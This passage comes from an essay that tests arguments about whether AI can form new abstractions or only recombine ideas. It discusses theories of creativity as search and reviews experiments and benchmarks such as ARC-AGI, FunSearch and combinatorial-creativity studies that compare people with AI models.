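The more serious problem is that we can prove a vector is outside a span, but we have no similar test for ideas, especially if we may recombine their parts. Hyperbolic geometry is one of Heninger's examples of an idea outside the span. But its new postulate is that through a point not on a given line, there are at least two lines parallel to that line. Readers of Euclid already had all the concepts in that statement, including "at least two". By Heninger's definition, then, the postulate was already inside the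 span.

He could reply that writing the sentence is easy and that Bolyai's achievement was seeing that it describes a coherent geometry. That is true, but it means Bolyai stood out for how well he understood and developed a recombination, and a defender of premise 1 would have to explain why a machine could not do that.

### Whether a network only recombines

If we take "span" literally, the simple function that Heninger mentions in step 2 makes step 3 false. In a tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, one unit calculates *x* − *y* and another calculates *y* − *x*. Each unit replaces a negative result with 0, and the network adds the two outputs.

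| *x* | *y* | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Now treat each column as a vector. To match the second and third rows, we would have to take *x* once and *y* once, but their sum in the last row is 2, not 0. So the output is outside the span of the inputs. If the units did not replace negative numbers with 0, this could never happen, and any number of layers would do no more than one. With that step, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs over a limited range. (Training may not find the right one, and networks often do badly on cases very different from those they learned from.)

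Heninger evidently uses "recombination" more loosely, to cover anything that depends only on a network's structure, training, input and random numbers. Step 3 is then true, but only because the list includes everything that determines the network's output. We could make a similar list for a person: brain structure, past experience, current perceptions and chance.

Heninger thinks brains differ from computers because neurons have complicated internal dynamics and connect in loops, so a brain may respond differently to the same input at different times. But something can be unpredictable without being creative, like the pattern made by spilled paint, and a computer can also be unpredictable if it gets random numbers from physical noise.

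### Where the first thoughts came from

Step 1 is too broad because it could also apply to a neural network, which starts with random weights and represents nothing about the world. If anything that begins with no thoughts and later has some must have enlarged the span of ideas, then a network could have done so too. Heninger would say that everything the network later represents comes from its training data. But Hume would say much the same of the first creatures that had thoughts, whose ideas copied what they sensed. To treat the two cases differently, Heninger has to count data as an input to the network without counting sensation as an input to the animal.

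Evolution produced the first thoughts through copying, random variation and selection. That process had no ideas, so its success suggests that new ideas can come from something that does not think. But it does not show that an individual person today can have ideas that are not combinations of what they have inherited and experienced.

### A language made by children

Heninger's best evidence about modern people is Nicaraguan Sign Language. He takes its history from Wikipedia and says he did not check it. According to that history, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until the late 1970s and used a few hundred signs or gestures with their families. In 1977 the government opened a school for deaf children with 40 pupils, which grew to 400 by 1983. The teachers didn't know any sign language and tried to teach lip-reading, which failed. An American linguist who came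 to help in 1986 found that the children had invented their own language, with verb conjugation and some very unusual grammar.

Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found grammar in under ten years by searching through possible gestures. That is plausible, but children may be born with brains prepared for language, so that they need only each other's company and some gestures to start from. The search would then have taken place over a long period of evolution, as Heninger's own story of how early humans might have acquired language suggests. Heninger also lists architecture first among the things a neural network recombines. If a network's structure counts as an input, then so does the structure of a child's brain, and the children were also recombining what they had.

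The case does show that a group can create something none of its members had before. Heninger notes that children who grow up with almost no human contact do not invent language. So a fair test of his first prediction would need a group of AI agents and plenty of time, as would a fair test of whether AI can come up with the concept of number.

### The problem of grain

Heninger discusses a case that is awkward for his view because chess programs seem to have produced a new idea. They advanced the pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters then learned the strategy from them. Heninger replies that the strategy was new only relative to known strategies, because the programs were searching through sequences of moves, and every sequence is a recombination of moves.

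This answer makes the claim that machines only recombine very hard to test, because anything counts as recombination if we choose small enough units. Whether *On the Origin of Species* was a recombination, for example, depends on the units we choose. Koestler uses Darwin to argue that originality consists in combining established ideas, and quotes a draft preface in which Darwin admitted to "scarcely any novelty in my theory".

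| Units | Was the book a recombination? |
|---|---|
| Letters | Entirely, like every other book in English |
| Words | Almost entirely |
| Ideas such as variation, inheritance and the struggle to survive | Largely |
| Whole theories of how species arise | Mostly not |

We therefore learn very little from calling something a recombination until we specify the units and the ways of combining them. A page of 2,000 characters, each a letter or a space, is one of more than 10²⁸⁰⁰ possible arrangements. These include all the best pages anyone has written and an enormous amount of nonsense.

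Deng (2024) argues in *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI* that AI can only make new connections between existing things, whereas people can also produce something entirely original. Deng grants that a poet rearranges existing words, but holds that the feelings behind the poem are original because nobody can have exactly the same experience twice. This compares words as general types with feelings as particular events. Nostalgia is a familiar type of feeling, just as "river" is a familiar word, and each occasion of either is unique. If being unrepeatable were enough for originality, every event would be original, however ordinary.

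Recombination separates people from machines only if, for some size of unit, machines can only rearrange existing units and people can do more. Letters don't meet this condition, because a language model can spell any word, including words nobody has used, from its fixed list of short pieces of text, and human authors also depend on a fixed alphabet. Sensations don't meet it either if Hume was right that people cannot imagine a simple sensation of a kind they have never had. A machine's inputs are easier to extend than a person's, since engineers can give it a sensor for infrared light or magnetic fields.

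Perhaps machines can only rearrange the concepts in their training data, while people can break concepts down and build different ones. This is the most promising candidate for a real limitation, but it cannot apply to machines in general, because DreamCoder broke down its own programs and built different ones. It may still apply to particular systems, and experiments would have to show which.

Mathematicians also change the units they combine. Once they had the name "group" for what Poincaré's three families of transformations shared, they could combine groups as easily as they had combined numbers. A theory that allows the units to change in this way can describe Poincaré's discovery as recombination, but only by including the abstraction that premise 1 is about.

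## Creativity as search through a large space

Even if every new idea recombines old material, someone still has to find the good combinations among an enormous number of bad ones. Another rival to premise 1 of the argument from abstraction holds that creativity consists in this search. On this view, creative people differ from everyone else mainly in how well they search a large space of possibilities. Computers search too, so there is no obvious reason they could not be creative in the same way.

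### Creative thinking as problem solving

Newell and Simon gave this view its classic form in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), a report they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw. They held that creative thinking is a special kind of problem solving with one or more of four features: its product is new and valuable, it requires the thinker to modify or reject accepted ideas, it takes strong motivation and persistence, and the problem is so vague at first that part of the task is to formulate it.

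Simon recalls in a memoir of Newell, published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), that Newell had studied under the mathematician George Pólya and learned from him about heuristic, "the art of guided search". One of Simon's favourite illustrations of why guidance matters is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly will get through about half of them on average before the safe opens. But if the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can deal with one dial at a time. That takes about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all, although the space and the solution are the same.

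A burglar opening a safe knows from the start what the possible settings are and what counts as success, but a composer writing a symphony usually does not. Simon (1973) argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that machines need no new kind of process to solve ill-structured ones. An architect, for example, may begin with a vague commission but can break it into parts that are definite enough to search. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) takes the same approach to science and holds that discovery needs no theory of its own.

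The second of the four features is still hard to explain. If accepted ideas define the space, it is not obvious how searching it could lead anyone to reject them.

### Changing the rules as a search one level up

Wiggins (2006) offers an answer to this puzzle in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. His framework consists mainly of a universe of possible items and three sets of rules. The table illustrates these with a simplified version of Kekulé's benzene problem, in which we want a molecule of six carbon atoms with one hydrogen atom on each.

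| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| U | The universe: every item anyone could consider, finished or not | All ways of joining carbon and hydrogen atoms |
| R | Rules that pick out the current conceptual space | Carbon has four bonds and hydrogen has one. The carbon atoms form an open string |
| T | Rules for moving from one item to another | Add a carbon atom to the end of the string with one, two or three bonds. After the sixth, fill the unused bonds with hydrogen |
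| E | Rules of evaluation | Each of the six carbon atoms must hold exactly one hydrogen atom |

The search produces 42 different strings. Twelve of them have six hydrogen atoms, but none has exactly one on each carbon, because an end carbon has only one carbon neighbour. If the end carbon holds a single hydrogen atom, its other three bonds must all go to that neighbour. The neighbour then has one bond left, which it needs for its own hydrogen, so it cannot connect to a third carbon atom.

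Wiggins calls this "conceptual uninspiration". The space contains nothing of value, so neither further exploration nor a better technique would help. Changing T helps only when the space contains something good that the searcher can't reach. For instance, a chemist who used only single bonds would find just one of the 42 strings, but could find the rest without changing R. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a tune in Bach's style at sight, with a student who struggles to do it. Both follow the same rules of harmony but use different techniques.

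To solve the benzene problem we have to change R, and Wiggins argues that this is also a search:

1. Write the rules down as sentences in some language.
2. Treat each set of sentences in that language as an item. All these sets together form a new universe.
3. Add rules that determine which sets make sense, how to get from one set to another, and which sets are good. At a minimum, a set is good if it lets the searcher reach something new that E values.
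4. Search the new universe as before, with sets of rules in place of molecules.

Here are four changes that such a search might try.

| Change to R | What the new space contains |
|---|---|
| Carbon has three bonds instead of four | Nothing of value |
| Strings may branch | Nothing of value, since every branch has an end |
| Strings may close | A ring with alternating single and double bonds |
| A carbon atom at the end may leave one bond unused | An open string with alternating double and single bonds |

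The third change gives Kekulé's ring, which works because a ring has no ends. The fourth also passes Wiggins's minimal test, but chemists would have had good reason to reject it. If carbon atoms could leave bonds unused, there should have been many other molecules that nobody had found. A standard for judging rules therefore has to consider everything a change allows. In *Transformation Is All You Need*, Luke and Cronin likewise expect the search for rules to need its own standard and to be much slower than an ordinary search.

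The observation about ends is a higher-level abstraction. It covers every open string, branched or not, and we can use it to identify which rule to change without trying the others. Wiggins thinks that a creator who transforms a space must be in some sense aware of its rules, and he puts happy accidents in a separate category. His account therefore agrees with much of premise 1. It differs from the argument from abstraction mainly on machines, because a program can also write down rules and search through alternatives to them.

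Luke and Cronin instead say that the benzene ring never broke Kekulé's rules, but was so unusual that he was unlikely to see it. On their account, transforming a space means changing which ideas a searcher is likely to reach. People need to do this because they have little working memory and get stuck, but Luke and Cronin acknowledge that computers may need it much less. It is hard to say who is right about Kekulé. Ritchie (2006) concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague to support testable claims, though he didn't think this prevented people from writing creative programs.

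### Surprise and the order of search

Yudkowsky's account of creativity fits either description of Kekulé. He says that a creative surprise is an idea you would choose if you thought of it, but would take a very long time to reach because it comes late in your order of search.

A creative idea must be both surprising and good. Information theory measures surprise in bits, and an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) of them. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses carries 20 bits, but nobody admires it. An engineer in the age of horse-drawn vehicles might be 99.99% sure that a good vehicle is never on fire. A car with an internal combustion engine breaks that rule, a surprise of about 13 bits, and still works as a vehicle. Pouring petrol into a buggy and lighting it breaks the same rule, but the buggy explodes. Yudkowsky concludes that every jump out of a system needs some standard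 by which the result is good.

In this definition, the order of search is the one that the surprised person would follow. An idea may surprise an engineer even though its inventor reached it by a routine method, so the definition describes creative products more than how people or machines arrive at them.

### Changes of goal and taste

Creative people often change their goals, but Yudkowsky argues that this is consistent with creativity as search, because they change local goals to serve deeper ones. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket may decide to walk, go to a restaurant or grow vegetables instead, because the deeper goal is to eat. Deciding to starve would be a more radical change of goal, but it would not be more creative.

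Changes of taste are harder for Yudkowsky to explain. Suppose listeners at first dislike a piece because it has no home key, but listeners fifty years later love it. The piece failed by the old taste. Judging it by the new taste is too easy a test, because for any piece we could describe a taste that ranks it first. Yudkowsky answers that if a change in our preferences looks like progress, then not just any change would have counted as progress, so we must be relying on some further standard.

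That seems right, but the further standard need not be a single, permanent one. Listeners might judge the new music by most of their old standards, such as whether a piece develops its ideas and holds together, and give up only the demand for a home key. Later they might use the remaining standards to revise another. After enough steps, they might have replaced all their original standards, with a reason for each change. Wiggins left changes in E to future work, but a program could make them in the same way, by searching for a better set of standards and using the standards it had kept to judge that set.

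If the greatest artists change taste without relying on any standard, as a defender of premise 1 could insist, it is hard to see why the change would be an achievement and not just a drift in fashion.

### Borges's library

Another objection is that the theory explains nothing, because any idea was already "in the space". Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" illustrates the problem. His library contains every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. Each book has 1,312,000 characters, so there are 25¹³¹²⁰⁰⁰ books, a number with 1,834,098 digits. They include every great novel that fits and every misprinted version of it.

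It would be absurd to explain a novel by saying that its author found it in a library of all possible books. Suppose the librarians give each book a shelf mark written in the same 25 symbols as the books. There are so many books that nearly all the shelf marks must be about as long as the books, so finding the right one would be as much work as writing the novel.

Explaining creativity as search requires specifying the order in which the author searches. Suppose a searcher uses a model that assigns every book a probability, and checks the most probable books first. A book with probability *p* is then among the first 1/*p*, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If the model predicts English so well that each character carries only one bit of surprise on average, a typical English book has a probability of 2⁻¹³¹²⁰⁰⁰. The number of books to check then has 394,952 digits, which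 is far smaller than it would be without the model but still too large for any search to finish.

The searcher therefore also needs to judge unfinished work, like the burglar who hears a click from each dial. If a writer needs 1,000 attempts to get a page right and can judge each page separately, a 410-page book takes 410,000 attempts. If the writer can judge only the complete book, and every page has to be right at once, it could take 1,000⁴¹⁰ attempts, or 10¹²³⁰.

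So only the order of search, including what the searcher can learn along the way, explains a discovery. The fact that an idea was already in the space doesn't explain how a person found it, nor does it make a machine's discovery less impressive. This account is compatible with premise 1, since forming an abstraction may be the best way to improve the order. For example, the observation about the ends of carbon strings rules out a whole region of the space without a search.

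Size alone doesn't make a search creative. Johnson points out in *Search and notions of creativity* that there are infinitely many whole numbers but only finitely many melodies of a given length, yet searching for the whole number that maximises some function hardly seems creative. He suggests that creative spaces have a richer structure, with parts that a searcher can discover and reuse. He also doubts that anyone could meaningfully search a space of "all physically possible actions".

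### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use a similar doubt to argue against machines. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, supply many of the details. One example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish.

1. The number of possible uses of a screwdriver is indefinite, because new uses appear as the world changes. Nobody could have short-circuited anything with one in 1265.
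2. We cannot deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell us that its corners can crack coconuts.
3. So nobody can list the uses in advance.
4. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that someone has specified in advance.
5. So algorithms cannot find new uses for things, though organisms can.

The first three steps are plausible, but step 4 is false if it means that someone must list the possibilities one by one. DreamCoder's designers never listed the functions it built. A program can combine descriptions, test them and keep what works, without deducing anything from earlier uses. Kauffman and Roli object that we don't yet have the symbols to name future uses. But people in 1265 had no word for a short circuit, and later generations formed one from existing letters.

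They could reply that a description means nothing until someone connects it with the world. They say of Borges's library that a book differs from random letters only through the meaning a reader gives it. This is a good reason to let a program test its ideas on real objects, as Jon Bird and Paul Layzell did in 2002 with an evolutionary algorithm. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) mentions their experiment. The algorithm rearranged the connections between real electronic components in search of a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. One of its circuits worked as a radio instead. It picked up a signal from nearby computers by using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, a use nobody had listed for them.

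Kauffman and Roli state one of their conclusions cautiously, saying that an animal's behaviour cannot be identical to a "non-embodied" Turing machine. This conclusion does not cover robots or programs that act on physical things, such as Bird and Layzell's.

Another response is that people set the goal of producing an oscillation, whereas organisms have goals of their own. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living things, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. In the July 2026 Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he still regards the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a basic difference between organisms and AI. This difference may be real, but whether a system chose its own goal does not affect whether it can find an unlisted way to achieve it.

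### Search without a fixed objective

Having a standard doesn't require having a distant goal. Budd and Scarfe's January 2026 essay draws on the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, who argues that ambitious goals are deceptive because the steps towards them often look nothing like them. YouTube, for example, started as a video dating site. Anyone who kept only the steps that seemed to lead towards the goal would discard the important ones, so Stanley recommends looking for whatever is new and interesting instead.

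Some of his evidence comes from Picbreeder, a 2007 website where people bred pictures, each drawn by a small neural network. The site showed a user several variations, the user chose one, and the site then varied that one. Users could also continue from pictures others had published. One line of pictures led to a skull, although the people who chose its ancestors weren't trying to make one. At some point a user had picked a symmetrical shape, and its descendants kept the symmetry. In the network that drew the skull, some of the numbers had clear roles. Changing one could open the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. When researchers trained the same kind of network directly on the finished picture, it drew an almost identical skull, but its internal structure was tangled.

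Budd and Scarfe admit that this comparison isn't quite fair, since a network that has to draw only one picture doesn't need a reusable structure. Still, the experiment suggests that the route to a result can affect what the searcher can do next. It isn't evidence that search can work without standards, because Picbreeder's users chose what they found interesting.

Budd and Scarfe cite a better standard than novelty alone, from Tim Rocktäschel's team at Google DeepMind. Under this standard, a system is open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer but are more predictable to an observer who has seen more of them.

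They conclude that the AI models of the time lacked the understanding that creative search needs, because the models had learned the results of human thought without the steps that led to them. They do not claim that AI could never have that understanding. They also quote a mathematician who said that reasoning models had contributed nothing profound to mathematics, but AI proofs later in 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

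### Who supplied the space and the score

AlphaGo's most famous move fits Yudkowsky's definition closely. In March 2016 DeepMind's program played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. Its 37th move in the second game amazed the commentators, and Lee called it "really creative and beautiful". One part of AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves, and it gave this one a probability of about 1 in 10,000, or roughly 13 bits of surprise, the same as for the burning vehicle. AlphaGo found the move because it also sampled many possible continuations, estimated its chances of winning from each, and concentrated on the moves that did best.

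AlphaGo is now an old program, and it was very narrow. As the philosopher Marta Halina pointed out, it couldn't play even a mild variant of Go without retraining. A program can also score well and still have serious gaps. KataGo, a later and stronger program, lost 97% of its games against an opponent that had learned to exploit its blunders but otherwise played badly.

DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) searched through programs instead of moves. A language model proposed changes to short programs, an automatic test scored them, and the best ones went into the model's next prompt. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three on a line (lines may wrap round the edges). In eight dimensions the previous record was 496 points, and FunSearch found a set of 512. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, so there are about 10¹⁹⁷⁵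 possible sets. Searching through short programs improves the order in which sets are tried, because sets with a regular pattern tend to have short programs and so come up early.

AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the same method to larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. The saving grows when the algorithm is used recursively, so two 16 × 16 matrices take 2,304 multiplications instead of the 2,401 needed with the Strassen-based method.

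| System | Where the space came from | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder | Its designers chose the type of network | Users chose the pictures |
| AlphaGo | The rules of Go | The rules of Go |
| FunSearch | People wrote a program with a gap to fill | People wrote the test |
| AlphaEvolve | People supplied a program and marked the parts to change | People wrote the test |

Budd and Scarfe argue that an external test makes a language model more creative within the area the test covers but confines it to that area. This is a fair description of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and it also applies to a lot of admired human work. Lee Sedol excelled at a game he didn't invent, and mathematicians often become famous for solving problems that other people posed.

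However, none of these four systems decided that a new question was worth asking, and Newell, Shaw and Simon counted formulating the problem as part of creative thinking. A program could also search for questions, but it would face the verifier gap, because the value of a good question may not be clear until long after someone asks it.

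## Tests of abstraction and rule-changing in people and AI models

Every idea is a recombination of something if the units are small enough, so no experiment can show otherwise. Researchers can more realistically look for a task where rearranging familiar material in the usual way gives one answer and a new abstraction gives another.

Language models were probably trained on the solution to the MU puzzle, so a correct answer from one of them proves little. If the third rule is changed to replace five I's, rather than three, with a U, MU is still impossible to reach, but for a different reason. The count of I's starts at 1, and doubling it or subtracting 5 never produces a multiple of 5. A model that repeats the well-known proof, which says the count can never be a multiple of 3, gets the right answer for a false reason, since the count can now reach 3 (1, 2, 4, 8, then 8 − 5 = 3). If the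 rule replaces four I's, MU is easy to reach from MI through MII and MIIII.

A model that handles all three versions can apply an abstraction to rules it hasn't seen. It may still have learned about remainders from a textbook, so we don't know whether it could have formed the abstraction for itself. To find that out, we would also have to control everything it had learned. This is very hard with a large model and impossible with a person, so in existing experiments researchers control only part of what was learned.

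### From a line to a plane

Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, tested whether people can generalise from examples on a line to the plane around it, which Ord would call hyperpolation. (Lucas here is the psychologist Christopher Lucas, not the philosopher who argued from Gödel's theorem.) The 33 participants saw two bars and had to predict the length of a third. They saw no numbers, but the lengths of the first two bars can be written as *x* and *y*, each running from 0 to 1. For each hidden rule, participants practised with feedback on 40 examples that all lay on a single line. They then made predictions without feedback for a grid of 36 points covering the whole square.

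More than one rule can fit the practice examples and give different answers away from the line. When the rule was the difference between the bars, |*x* − *y*|, a second rule that ignored *x* and multiplied the distance of *y* from 0.5 by about 1.41 fitted all 40 examples equally well. For *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.5, the first rule gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.

Each participant learned some rules in their original form and others with the whole square, including the practice line, rotated a quarter turn. This rotation doesn't change the shape of the rule's graph, but it makes the rule harder to put into words.

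| Original rule | Average error | Rule after the turn | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.039 | 1 − *y* | 0.055 |
| The average of *x* and *y* | 0.071 | The average of *x* and 1 − *y* | 0.151 |
| *x* times *y* | 0.092 | *x* times 1 − *y* | 0.140 |
| The difference between *x* and *y* | 0.123 | The difference between *x* and 1 − *y* | 0.247 |
| The larger of *x* and *y* | 0.046 | The larger of *x* and 1 − *y* | 0.130 |

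With the original rules, most people's predictions across the square fitted the true rule better than any alternative Lucas and colleagues considered. Many people could also state the rule, for example as "the larger of the two values". With the turned rules, people did clearly worse in four cases out of five and often said they were confused.

People can therefore go beyond a line of data, but they seem to do it by recognising a rule they already know. Lucas and colleagues explain the results by proposing that people have a mental toolkit of such rules. They wrote a program with a similar toolkit, and it made much the same predictions as people except on the turned difference rule. The experiment was small, with as few as 11 people completing some versions. It doesn't suggest that this type of generalising requires anything a computer lacks, and it doesn't show people forming a new concept.

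### Working out unstated rules

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, in which the solver has to find less familiar rules. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill in every shape that has a hole. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover what their actions do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

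ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test was released. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 are very different from these earlier scores.

| Test | People | Best commercial model at first | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
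| ARC-AGI-2 | About 75% of those who try a typical puzzle solve it | 37.6% (December 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% |

GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Several models from Google and Anthropic have scores above 90% on all three tests.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on what a model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In another set-up, the developer's software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the other. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The best standard score is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had described the effect earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores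 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. Human players remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, so the set-up that preserves reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people.

GPT-6 Astra was also efficient, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves.

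*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which similar work is easier to see. Its agents use an openly available language model without internet access. They test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files for later use. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games. Some of these scripts may be new primitives by Cao and Yang's definition, but nobody seems to have tested whether deleting them lowers the score. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design choices, so the scripts may account for only a small part of it.

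These results are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat solutions they have seen. They also mean that ARC-AGI no longer supports the claim that people are better than machines at abstracting from a few examples. Some doubt remains about how far the skill extends. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) raises the problem of "knowledge-dependent overfitting", in which a model does well partly because it knows this type of puzzle from training. The winner of the 2025 contest made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles.

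The larger limitation is that a designer has already thought of every rule in the tests. Solvers have to find the rule, but they never have to decide to abandon an accepted one. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Its designers will need a way to score ideas they haven't thought of themselves.

### Finding what two things share

A test can avoid a single correct answer by asking for inventions. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, do this with random pairs of things, such as a blue whale and a mattress. (Three of them also devised the theory that ranks a field's constraints by how much depends on them.) A revised version from autumn 2026 covers 35 models and 75 people, who did three tasks:

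- **Association:** link the two things by a chain of true statements. Radio leads to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", van Gogh and *The Starry Night*.
- **Analogy:** find matching relations and use them to invent something. A whale's skin hosts barnacles as a mattress's cover hosts dust mites, so the whale could have a grooming drone to match the mattress's vacuum cleaner.
- **Blending:** describe an abstract structure that both things share, then invent something that combines them. For Adam Smith and bacteria, one model described "autonomous agents whose local signals generate collective order without central control", and invented a "market colony".

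| Task | Valid answers from models | Valid answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

Blending was hardest for both people and models. The models usually failed at the first step, finding a structure the two concepts share. For photosynthesis and bread, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true only of bread. When the models did find a valid shared structure, they described a coherent invention 97.1% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern an "abstraction bottleneck".

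Models had the most trouble with the step that requires a higher-level abstraction, which a defender of the argument from abstraction might welcome. But people had even more trouble with the same task, so although the result suggests that abstraction is difficult, it doesn't suggest that only humans are capable of it.

The comparison with people is rough. The participants were online volunteers, not scientists or artists, and any question they skipped scored zero. Other language models judged the answers. When the three judges of analogies and blends agreed with one another, they matched human judgment 75% of the time. General knowledge also helps with association, and language models have an enormous amount of it. The models tended to link things through named people and places, whereas people used everyday objects and feelings.

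About one in five of the models' 2,070 inventions shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. For blends alone, the share was 37.3%. When asked to blend opera with documentary film, for example, one model came up with a "testimony opera" and another with a "docu-opera", and both intercut archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. An idea that several models produce independently may still be new in history, but a thousand models that produce similar ideas may add little to what one of them would find.

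### Changing an assumption on request

None of these tasks requires changing a rule. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) describes a method for doing so. The method separates a problem's fixed requirements from assumptions that could change. A language model then proposes different assumptions, keeps those that preserve the original task and open up new solutions, and solves the problem under them. For example, when planning traffic over a one-lane bridge, one might drop the assumption that drivers arrive whenever they like. The method also has modes for combining ideas and for exploring under the existing rules, so it covers all three of Boden's kinds of creativity.

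Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tried the method with GPT-4o on three small design problems, producing ten solutions to each problem with each method. Ten PhD students rated the solutions for novelty and usefulness from 0 to 1.

| Method | Bridge traffic | Electricity prices | Bringing social groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing assumptions | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Exploring under the existing rules | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
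| Combining ideas | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Best of four ordinary prompting methods | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, a newer model, for comparison | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Changing assumptions scored highest on the first two problems, but with ten solutions per method, its lead of 0.03 on the bridge problem could easily be chance. On a separate set of 100 problems that asked for scientific hypotheses, the rule-changing mode came sixth of seven methods with the small model Qwen3-14B, and exploring came first. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani think scientific problems leave less room for changing rules. In some failed cases, the model had also found a promising change but failed to work out its consequences. When they made the model work out a consequence first, the mode's average rank in those cases rose from seventh to between second and third.

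So even fairly old models can question an assumption and sometimes do better as a result. But they didn't decide that the problem called for this, because the method required it. A more informative test would give today's models a mix of problems, some impossible under a stated but optional rule and others merely hard, and check whether they question the rule only on the impossible ones. A model that dropped assumptions whenever it got stuck would do badly on the merely hard ones.

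### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto suggest that ratings of untested research ideas can be misleading. In 2024 they recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language technology. Some wrote a new research idea, and others reviewed those ideas alongside a language model's, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible. Most of the writers had come up with their idea for the study, so it may not have been their best.

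In 2025 Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. After this work, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, for both novelty and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

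The study fairly tested ideas that nobody had tried in advance, but it used a model from 2024, which could not run experiments on its ideas before proposing them. A current agent often can, at least in computer science, and could discard the ideas that fail. The study shows that an idea's apparent novelty is a poor guide to its quality, but it is weak evidence about what the best systems can do now.

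It also doesn't distinguish abstraction from recombination. A reviewer can call an idea novel because it combines two methods that nobody had combined before, and most of the human ideas in such a study probably do that too.

### Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This much harder test would control what the model had learned, which none of the other experiments on models does. Heninger's proposal to leave hyperbolic geometry or cubism out of the training data has the same purpose.

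General relativity is a good test case because its predictions differ from those of a clever combination of older ideas. In 1911 Einstein combined existing physics with his principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and calculated that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. In 1915, using a theory in which space is also curved, he got about twice as much, and observers of an eclipse in 1919 found results close to the larger figure. A model that answered 0.83 would have matched Einstein's work of 1911, while one that derived 1.7 would have gone further. The model could also check its theory against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory explains.

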